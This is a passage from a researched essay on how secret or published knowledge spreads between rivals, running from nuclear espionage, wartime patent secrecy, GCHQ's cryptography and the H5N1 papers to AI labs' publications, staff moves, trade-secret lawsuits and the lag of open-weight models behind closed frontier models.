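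Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied its design. Historians agree that espionage helped, but not on how much. The historian David Holloway believed that it saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). An account on the site Weapons and Warfare credits Fuchs and Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos spy, with saving "probably a year to two years". *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that two historians had identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer.

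American forecasts seem to support the higher figures. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* cites one post-war estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in about 1951, and reports that the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. But the forecasters may just have underrated Soviet science. Peierls recalled that many scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues expected a bomb much sooner than the politicians did.

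The Soviet shortage of uranium and plutonium is a reason to favour the lower figures. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. According to Holloway, Kurchatov thought that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The larger reactor for making plutonium started only in 1948. The plutonium for the first bomb, which Kurchatov showed Stalin in 1949, was all the country had. The Soviet Union was therefore like an AI lab that has a method but is waiting for chips. If its physicists could have designed their own bomb while the reactors were being built, Fuchs's drawings saved little time. Information that helped them build the reactors may have saved more.

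The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison with the fission bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, but they turned out to be misleading. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Pais he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about it, since that would set them back several years. Peierls's review says that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb with features similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test. The Soviets had taken four years to match the first fission bomb, with a great deal of help from spies. By the 1950s their scientists had far better laboratories and much more experience, so the comparison can't show how many months espionage saved, but it does make it hard to believe that they depended on stolen designs.

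The atomic bombing of Japan probably sped up the Soviet project more than the spies did. In early 1945 the project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the country's highest priority, and by 1951 it involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work and gave Stalin an urgent reason to want one. Secrecy about the design could not have prevented either effect.

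### Wartime patents

Individual histories like these can't show what would have happened with more or less secrecy. The economist Daniel Gross (2022) compared thousands of cases in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. Officials from four agencies reviewed applications that might matter to the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disclosed their inventions faced up to two years in prison. At the end of November 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Most of the few hundred exceptions concerned nuclear energy.

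Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. The secret patents later attracted more citations despite the delay. Gross instead relied on the secrecy orders ending together, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared each secret patent with others from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy lasted. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, a change in the gap reflects the effect of secrecy. Gross found little sign that the standard had changed.

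Among companies without wartime research contracts, long secrecy reduced the chance that anyone later built on an invention. Relative to comparable patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed within three or four years, then faded. So secrecy seems to have prevented a round of early follow-on inventions without making people forget the ideas for good. Gross found no such effect for government research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers.

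The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies with a high share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies reacted most. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the result, because large companies would then have reacted more strongly. He also searched the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical maker Du Pont for new chemical terms from patents, and found almost none from secret patents, while terms from other patents appeared about 10% of the time.

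To test whether the orders kept the inventions hidden, Gross tracked how often new technical words from patent titles appeared in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents until 1945, when use of the secret patents' words jumped. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, although other wartime security measures helped. It can't show that Germany or Japan lacked them, because enemy engineers could have stolen an invention or developed it themselves without publishing anything. The study therefore measures the harm of secrecy to American inventors much better than it measures the delay to their enemies.

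### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept one of its discoveries secret for 24 years, but outsiders needed less than four to find it themselves.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that they could in principle do without one, by a method now called public-key cryptography, but he had no practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem from a colleague and worked out a solution at home that evening.

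In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers to get N and makes N public. To send a number M as the message, the sender raises M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and the message 2 becomes 8, the remainder when 2³³ is divided by 33. The recipient uses the primes to calculate a second power that undoes the first. Here it is 17, and dividing 8¹⁷ by 33 leaves 2, the original message. An eavesdropper needs the primes to find that second power, and splitting N into its primes is extremely hard when N has hundreds of digits.

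Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, gives the dates of the secret papers and of their public counterparts:

| Idea | Secret paper at GCHQ | Public version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared key | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | about 6½ years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | about 3 years 4 months |
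| A simple way to agree on a key in public | August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 3 months |

(Malcolm Williamson wrote up the last idea well after he had it, so the true gap is longer.)

RSA, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's method, is so close to Cocks's earlier one that Ellis described Cocks's version as a special case of it. The public researchers don't seem to have had help from a leak. Whitfield Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Realizing that a solution was possible seems to have been harder than finding one. After Diffie and Martin Hellman published the problem, outsiders found a practical method within about a year, whereas the few people at GCHQ who knew of the problem had needed almost four.

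GCHQ gained very little from its lead. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency shared his method with its intelligence allies but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive to use. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its importance. He goes too far in saying that the agency did not see it as a way to manage keys, since that was the problem Ellis set out to solve. But he also points out that nobody at GCHQ thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Businesses needed to deal securely with strangers more than soldiers did, and their researchers found uses that the agency had missed.

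### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do.

In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. The American board then reviewed revised versions and reversed its position in March, voting unanimously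 to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

Supporters of redaction argued that very few laboratories could do this work and that a full description would increase the number. They said even well-meaning laboratories might let a virus escape. They also argued that most readers could learn what mattered from the conclusions, and that a mistake could cost an enormous number of lives.

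Opponents replied that health officials in countries with H5N1 needed to know which mutations to look for. They also thought most of the information was already available. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and a skilled team that knew the goal could get much of the rest from earlier publications. No one had found a workable way to share the details with only the hundreds of legitimate users.

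Much of the disagreement was about whether a malicious group would lack the information or the skill. Redaction helps against capable virologists who would take years to find the right changes on their own. It does little against a group that couldn't do the work even with full instructions, or against experts who could soon repeat it without the instructions.

The request to redact two flu papers delayed the details by about six months, and nobody knows whether it delayed anyone dangerous. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, so it probably slowed the field more than the attempted redactions did.

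### When silence bought time

Withholding research is easiest when few groups can do the work and they know how few they are. In early 1939, only the teams in Paris and at Columbia were running the crucial neutron experiment. According to Weart, both believed that laboratories everywhere were doing it, so the French thought they would lose the credit if they waited. Reliable information about how few competitors they had might have helped Szilard's plan to withhold results more than another appeal to conscience.

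Nearly all of the capable groups also have to agree, because one refusal can make everyone else's silence pointless. Szilard disputed this. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, since the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. Columbia never tested this. A year later physicists accepted Breit's plan, largely because Germany was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also made silence easier for authors to accept by promising to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who had not yet established their reputations.

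Withholding a result gains little time if others can easily work it out themselves, especially if the method is already published. Carbon's absorption of neutrons was difficult to measure, and the Germans got it wrong. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb was easier to work out. Peierls had published a paper on how to do such calculations, after wondering whether he should. In 1940, he and Otto Frisch calculated in Britain that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough, and they kept the result secret. But two Soviet physicists used Peierls's paper to reach a figure of 10 kilograms by 1941, as Holloway explains.

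Finally, competitors must not be able to infer the secret from the absence of publications. Physicists had published so much about fission that Flyorov noticed the gap when they stopped, even though Breit's committee still let harmless papers through. GCHQ had never published its research, so outsiders had no gap to notice. The biosecurity board had to make its request in public, which alerted others that the two papers were worth studying.

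## What do rivals learn from an AI lab's papers, software and departing staff?

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers posted their best methods online within months, often with code, and people at competing companies could read them the same day. Nobody was asking them to hold back, as Szilard and Breit had asked nuclear physicists to do.

### The transformer

In June 2017 eight Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier language programs mostly processed a passage one word at a time, updating a running summary, so they couldn't start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. It therefore suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, and it can link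 a word directly to one that appeared hundreds of words earlier.

Google also released code. The larger version of its transformer took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips, so almost any serious research group could repeat the experiment. OpenAI staff were already training older kinds of network to predict text, and co-founder Ilya Sutskever later recalled that they saw the transformer's promise within a day. In June 2018, a year after Google's paper, OpenAI described its first GPT model, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then needed only a little extra training for tasks such as answering questions. OpenAI cited Google's paper and took its exact variant of the design from another Google paper, about generating Wikipedia articles.

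The citations make this a very clear knowledge spillover, but they don't show how long OpenAI would have taken without the paper. University researchers had introduced attention, the word-comparison method in the paper's title, in 2014, and many groups were building on it. Someone else would probably have found a similar design, but it might have taken six months or several years.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. All eight of its authors eventually left Google, and one, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI had been building transformers for three years by then, so it can't have learned the design by hiring him. Google got a US patent on the transformer in 2019 but hasn't used it to stop competitors.

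### How to spend the money

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine co-authors, nearly all at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the amount of training text, the total computation or the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For total computation *C*, with the other two chosen well, the curve was:

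loss ∝ *C*^−0.05

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. A company could therefore train a few small models, draw the curve and forecast how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying for it. The team also found that details such as the number of layers mattered little within wide limits, so readers could skip much of the search for a better model shape.

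The paper also included a rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. A lab with ten times more computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times as much text. The curves couldn't be used to predict which abilities a lower loss would bring. OpenAI demonstrated some of those abilities in May 2020 with GPT-3, and other companies soon built models of similar or greater size.

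| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 |
| LLaMA (largest version) | Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 1,400 |

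(A token is a word or part of a word.)

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which corrected the rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and training text. After training more than 400 models, they found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with ten times more computation should increase each about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

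DeepMind's researchers traced the error to measurements that Kaplan's team had taken partway through long training runs. Training programs usually make large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones towards the end. A model measured before the adjustments have become small performs worse than it would have if the run had been planned to stop there. The measurements therefore made short training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted the comparison between model sizes.

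The error makes the copying easier to see. Four developers trained models of very different sizes on almost the same amount of text, which is hard to explain if each had worked out the best amount alone. Some may have copied GPT-3 instead of following the rule, but the amount came from OpenAI either way. The paper probably sped up rivals by persuading them to spend money, but it also led them to waste some of it on models that were too large.

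Meta's researchers cited DeepMind's correction within 11 months, when they released LLaMA. They trained their smaller models on even more text than DeepMind's rule suggested, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. Meta could have found the correction itself with a few hundred training runs, but the paper saved it the cost of those runs and the time needed to suspect they were worth doing.

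### Free software, and software that rivals could watch

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to files, calendars, databases and other tools, along with free code for using it. Such connections make AI models more useful at work. Without a common standard, each application needs a separate connection to each tool, so ten applications and 100 tools need 1,000 connections. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one, or 110 in all. OpenAI announced its support for the protocol in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April. That December Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

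Anthropic deliberately gave away its standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It gained when rivals adopted the standard, because fewer toolmakers would have supported one that worked only with Claude. The rivals improved their products immediately, since they could use every connection that outside developers had already written, but they learned almost nothing about how to train a better model.

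Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and lets Claude read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they fail. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, seven weeks later, and Google released its own, Gemini CLI, in June.

Anthropic kept Claude Code's source code private, but anyone who used the program could see how it worked with a programmer, which commands it ran and when it asked for permission. Customers could also take it apart, because it ran on their own computers. One developer did so and posted the result, which Anthropic had removed. OpenAI and Google published the source code of their own tools, so Anthropic could study its imitators more easily than they could study Claude Code.

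OpenAI could have built a simple terminal tool in seven weeks, but it may have started earlier. A free program named Aider had let models edit code from a terminal since 2023, so the basic idea was already public. Claude Code probably contributed mainly by showing that programmers would trust a model with longer tasks. Rivals couldn't learn how Anthropic had trained Claude to do those tasks reliably just by watching it, so they needed good models of their own to match it.

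### What researchers know but don't publish

Much of what a lab knows is tacit knowledge, which its staff picked up through practice and might struggle to write down. It includes knowing which experiments failed. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions, each takes a month to test, and only one works. A team that tests them in random order will need 5.5 months on average. If a recruit knows that three fail, the average drops to four months, and if the recruit knows which one works, the team needs only a month. Papers usually describe the solution that worked, so a recruit's knowledge of failures is most useful on problems that nobody has published on yet.

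Keeping a large training run going also takes practice. Thousands of chips work together for weeks, some of them break, and the loss can suddenly spike. The loss spiked about 20 times when Google trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. Each time, the engineers went back to a saved copy from roughly 100 steps before the spike, skipped the next few hundred batches of text and resumed training. The same batches caused no trouble when the engineers fed them to the model at a different stage, which suggested that bad text alone wasn't the cause.

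Google described that trick in its 2022 paper, and Meta went further the same year by publishing the logbook of a training run with at least 35 manual restarts. So people can write down some tacit knowledge once they decide to. But a logbook records only how one team handled its own problems, while an engineer who has been through several such runs can often guess what is wrong with a new one.

Anthropic's founders had that experience. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020. Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, also founders, had co-written the scaling-law paper, and Brown had led the engineering for GPT-3. In December 2021, within a year of starting the company, the founders published experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their record probably also helped them raise their first large funding round. Their departure is the best-documented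 case of staff taking knowledge from one frontier lab to another, and both labs were safety-focused.

### The hiring contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to buy rivals' experience by hiring their researchers. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites press reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million. At the end of June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed 11 recruits in a memo to staff, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

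By July 2026 Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the recruits contributed, because Meta also spent heavily on chips. Wang and colleagues take Meta's cutting of more than 600 AI jobs in October 2025 as a sign that hiring famous researchers doesn't guarantee results. This is weak evidence, because the cuts spared the new group that most of the star recruits had joined.

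Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who led work on Claude Code, left Anthropic in July 2025 for the company that makes Cursor, a competing coding tool, and returned about two weeks later.

### Can an employer stop its staff from teaching a rival?

Google DeepMind has tried to keep departing staff from taking their knowledge straight to rivals, at least in Britain, where courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the lab had barred some British staff from working for competitors for six months after leaving, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. After a year, a recruit's knowledge of the lab's experiments is much less useful, because rivals will have run many of the same ones, but good judgement about how to run experiments loses much less of its value.

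California employers can't enforce non-competes, and since 2024 they have had to tell employees that any non-competes in their contracts are void. Some employers sue over trade secrets instead. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* quotes lawyers who say AI companies increasingly use such suits against competitors and former staff.

Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there, including source code for Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had shown that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not that OpenAI had done anything wrong. xAI then narrowed its claim to a presentation that one engineer gave while OpenAI was recruiting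 him, in which he allegedly revealed how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed that claim on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from trying again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of its legal fees. By early December news outlets had reported neither a decision on the fees nor an appeal.

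A company breaks the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act if it wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses a trade secret. Lin held that a company doesn't "acquire" a secret just by listening to a job candidate who volunteers it, as the trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The candidate may be liable, but the company isn't unless it sought the secret out or used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that Lin also found that asking recruits about their past work isn't encouraging theft. A lab can therefore learn something from a rival's engineers in job interviews, even if it never hires them.

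Using the secret would still be illegal but hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, also by Tishler, describes how plaintiffs have proved such use with other technologies. In one case, a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as the original. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide sued a firm started by its former chief executive. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the abilities the new firm showed only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. The judge accepted this as evidence of copying and granted a preliminary injunction.

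WeRide argued that its rival had moved faster than it otherwise would have. The ten-week lag became strong evidence once an expert had testified how long the work should have taken. The same argument would be harder to make against a frontier lab, which has thousands of staff and releases better models every few months anyway. Even the lab's own researchers usually can't trace one of a model's abilities to a particular piece of code.

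Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, has gone better for the plaintiff, though it concerns secrets about consumer devices rather than model training. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews, and that another former employee downloaded files from Apple's network after leaving. OpenAI denies wanting or needing Apple's secrets. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using the disputed secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use them and to have 14 employees' devices copied for inspection, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. OpenAI has also accused an employee who returned to Apple of taking more than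 a hundred confidential OpenAI files, but Apple says it has found no evidence of this.

Courts act more readily against individuals who take files. xAI obtained a restraining order in its separate case against the engineer whom OpenAI was recruiting, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) also reported a criminal investigation. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes this as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. None of these cases would stop an engineer who leaves without files but remembers which experiments failed.

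### Two studies of where AI workers go

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain by hiring one another's AI staff. The two main recent studies use job histories that Revelio Labs, a data company, compiled from sources such as online professional profiles.

Wang and colleagues used about 460 million job records from the United States between 2010 and 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms and identified about 1.2 million AI workers. Then they calculated an "AI pool" for each of 3,502 public companies:

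AI pool = Σ (AI workers as a share of all staff at source company *i*) × (share of the firm's AI recruits who came from *i*)

If a firm hires three AI workers from a company where 10% of staff work on AI, and one from a company where 2% do, its pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. The economists then compared firms with similar materials, capital and labour, and found that those with larger pools sold only slightly more. The estimated contribution is about 0.5%, which in this type of model means that a firm with double the pool would have roughly 0.35% higher sales.

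Earlier studies put the contribution from hiring ordinary IT workers at 2% to 3%. But IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce in those studies, while AI workers made up only 0.2% in the study by Wang and colleagues. They conclude that, relative to each group's share of the workforce, AI spillovers are two to three times as large as IT spillovers. Those rounded figures give a ratio between 1.7 and 2.5, so "about twice" would be safer.

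They also report that firms gained mainly by hiring from companies with flat hierarchies and a habit of running experiments. The finding about flat hierarchies is doubtful because their measure of flatness may mostly pick out large companies. They divided the number of employees by the number of management levels, and counted at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20.

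Successful firms may attract better recruits, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but shouldn't directly affect the hiring firm's sales. The results still suggested that hiring helped firms, but they don't show whether the benefit came from secrets that workers brought with them or from general skill they would have had anyway.

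Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used 535 million records from 58 countries to study moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They scored a firm higher if it hired AI workers from other high-scoring firms. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value, including debt, was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for its workforce and assets. The link with earnings was weaker and could have been due to chance. In a separate test, firms that rose sharply in the ranking later became about 10% more valuable than similar firms that had not.

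Investors may have been rewarding the knowledge that recruits brought. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a firm's good prospects may instead have attracted both recruits and investors. They also found that the top tenth of firms received 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010, although the firms at the centre of the network changed fairly often.

Neither study can show what frontier labs learn from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout both periods, so Li and colleagues' network leaves them out, and Wang and colleagues could count them only as places that workers came from. Li and colleagues also treated each parent company and its subsidiaries as one firm, so their data don't include moves between DeepMind and the rest of Google. Most of the workers in both studies probably did work such as forecasting sales or detecting fraud. An average over more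 than a million of them is very weak evidence about the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model.

### Which channels reach careless labs?

| Channel | Time to reach a rival | What it carries | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Days to read, months to use | Methods and measurements, seldom failures | The lab, until it publishes |
| Free code and standards | The same day | Working tools | The lab, until it releases them |
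| Products | Weeks or months | What is possible and what customers like | The lab, by not selling them |
| Job interviews | Hours | Hints about current projects | The candidate |
| Staff who move | Weeks, or up to a year with a British non-compete | Judgement, practical skill and knowledge of failures | The employee, or an employer who pays enough |
| Stolen files | Minutes | Exact code and settings | The lab's security team, and sometimes a court afterwards |

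Any rival can read a lab's published papers. Google's transformer paper was as useful to a careless company as to a careful one, provided both had enough chips and skilled staff. Employees choose where they work, though, and some care how a lab treats safety. If they mostly leave less careful labs for more careful ones, the careful labs could gain more from these moves than they lose.

The available figures suggest that staff move to more careful labs more often than they leave them for less careful ones. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If SignalFire was comparing numbers of people instead of rates, the larger staffs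 of OpenAI and DeepMind would explain part of the gap. Pay, Anthropic's rapid growth and the quality of its models may also have attracted people who had no strong views on safety. The eight employees in the xAI lawsuit also moved to a lab that the Future of Life Institute grades more highly. Meta's recruits moved in the opposite direction soon after SignalFire published its estimate.

A careful lab can leak knowledge to rivals even if it hires far more of their staff than it loses to them, because employees who take knowledge to a new lab don't remove it from the old one. If eight engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic and one moves the other way, OpenAI can still learn whatever that one engineer knows.

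## How far behind are the followers, and does copying explain how close they are?

If rivals can learn so much from one another, followers should catch up quickly. Outsiders can measure the speed of catching up far more easily than they can find out what one engineer took to a new job.

### The two years after GPT-3

Two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the researcher Ben Cottier studied who had matched it, how they did it and what it cost them. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents his case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

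DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so the gap between announcements was 19 months. The first model as good as GPT-3 that was available to outsiders was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for access. Meta had set out to replicate GPT-3. The only other group known to have tried, the research collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

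| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Computing cost including trial runs and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

(The brackets give 90% confidence ranges, in millions of dollars.)

Meta's total computing bill was about 12% of OpenAI's, while the imitators that Mansfield studied spent about 65% as much as the innovators. But OpenAI's paper doesn't account for the whole saving. Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, and its newer chips could be up to six times as efficient, so better chips could explain most of the difference. Meta also built on free training software from the chipmaker Nvidia.

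Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle for most followers, followed by expertise. Data cost relatively little, and most of the important ideas were already published. Money and skill could partly replace each other. A team with $2 million for computing would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With $10 million, it could have afforded some failed runs and would have needed only about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience.

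DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build a huge language model, but they weren't convinced it was worth building. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the strongest accelerator, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Excitement took off after people with access to the model began posting its output on Twitter, not when the paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind was already building larger models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

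GPT-3 sped up its strongest rivals mainly through a demonstration effect, perhaps with some competitive pressure. Cottier's best guess is that it brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. One researcher at a safety lab told him it was about a year. Cottier's range is so wide that OpenAI could have hardly mattered or could have changed the course of the field. Nobody has produced a better estimate for GPT-3, even though it is one of the best-documented cases.

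### The gap in late 2026

Current estimates of the lag mostly concern open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their developers can't recall them after release. These models are also a reasonable proxy for less careful followers, since four of the five companies the Future of Life Institute graded lowest release them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached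 177 days earlier.

A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot's customers could already use it over the internet (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released its weights. A reader could therefore quote 52, 64 or 93 days for the same model on the same index.

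Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in a similar way but with its own indices. These combine many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, by assuming roughly that

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and α together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models took both tests.

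Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used them to compare Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. Closed models therefore passed GLM-5.3's level six or seven months before October. Mantell and Stewart add that some models took only a few of the tests.

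Two other comparisons help explain why the figures differ. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs its own cybersecurity tests, some short and some requiring a model to work its way through a simulated network. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on benchmarks with public questions to results on benchmarks with secret ones.

| Who measured | What | Follower | Gap |
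|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | Best open-weight models, on average | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
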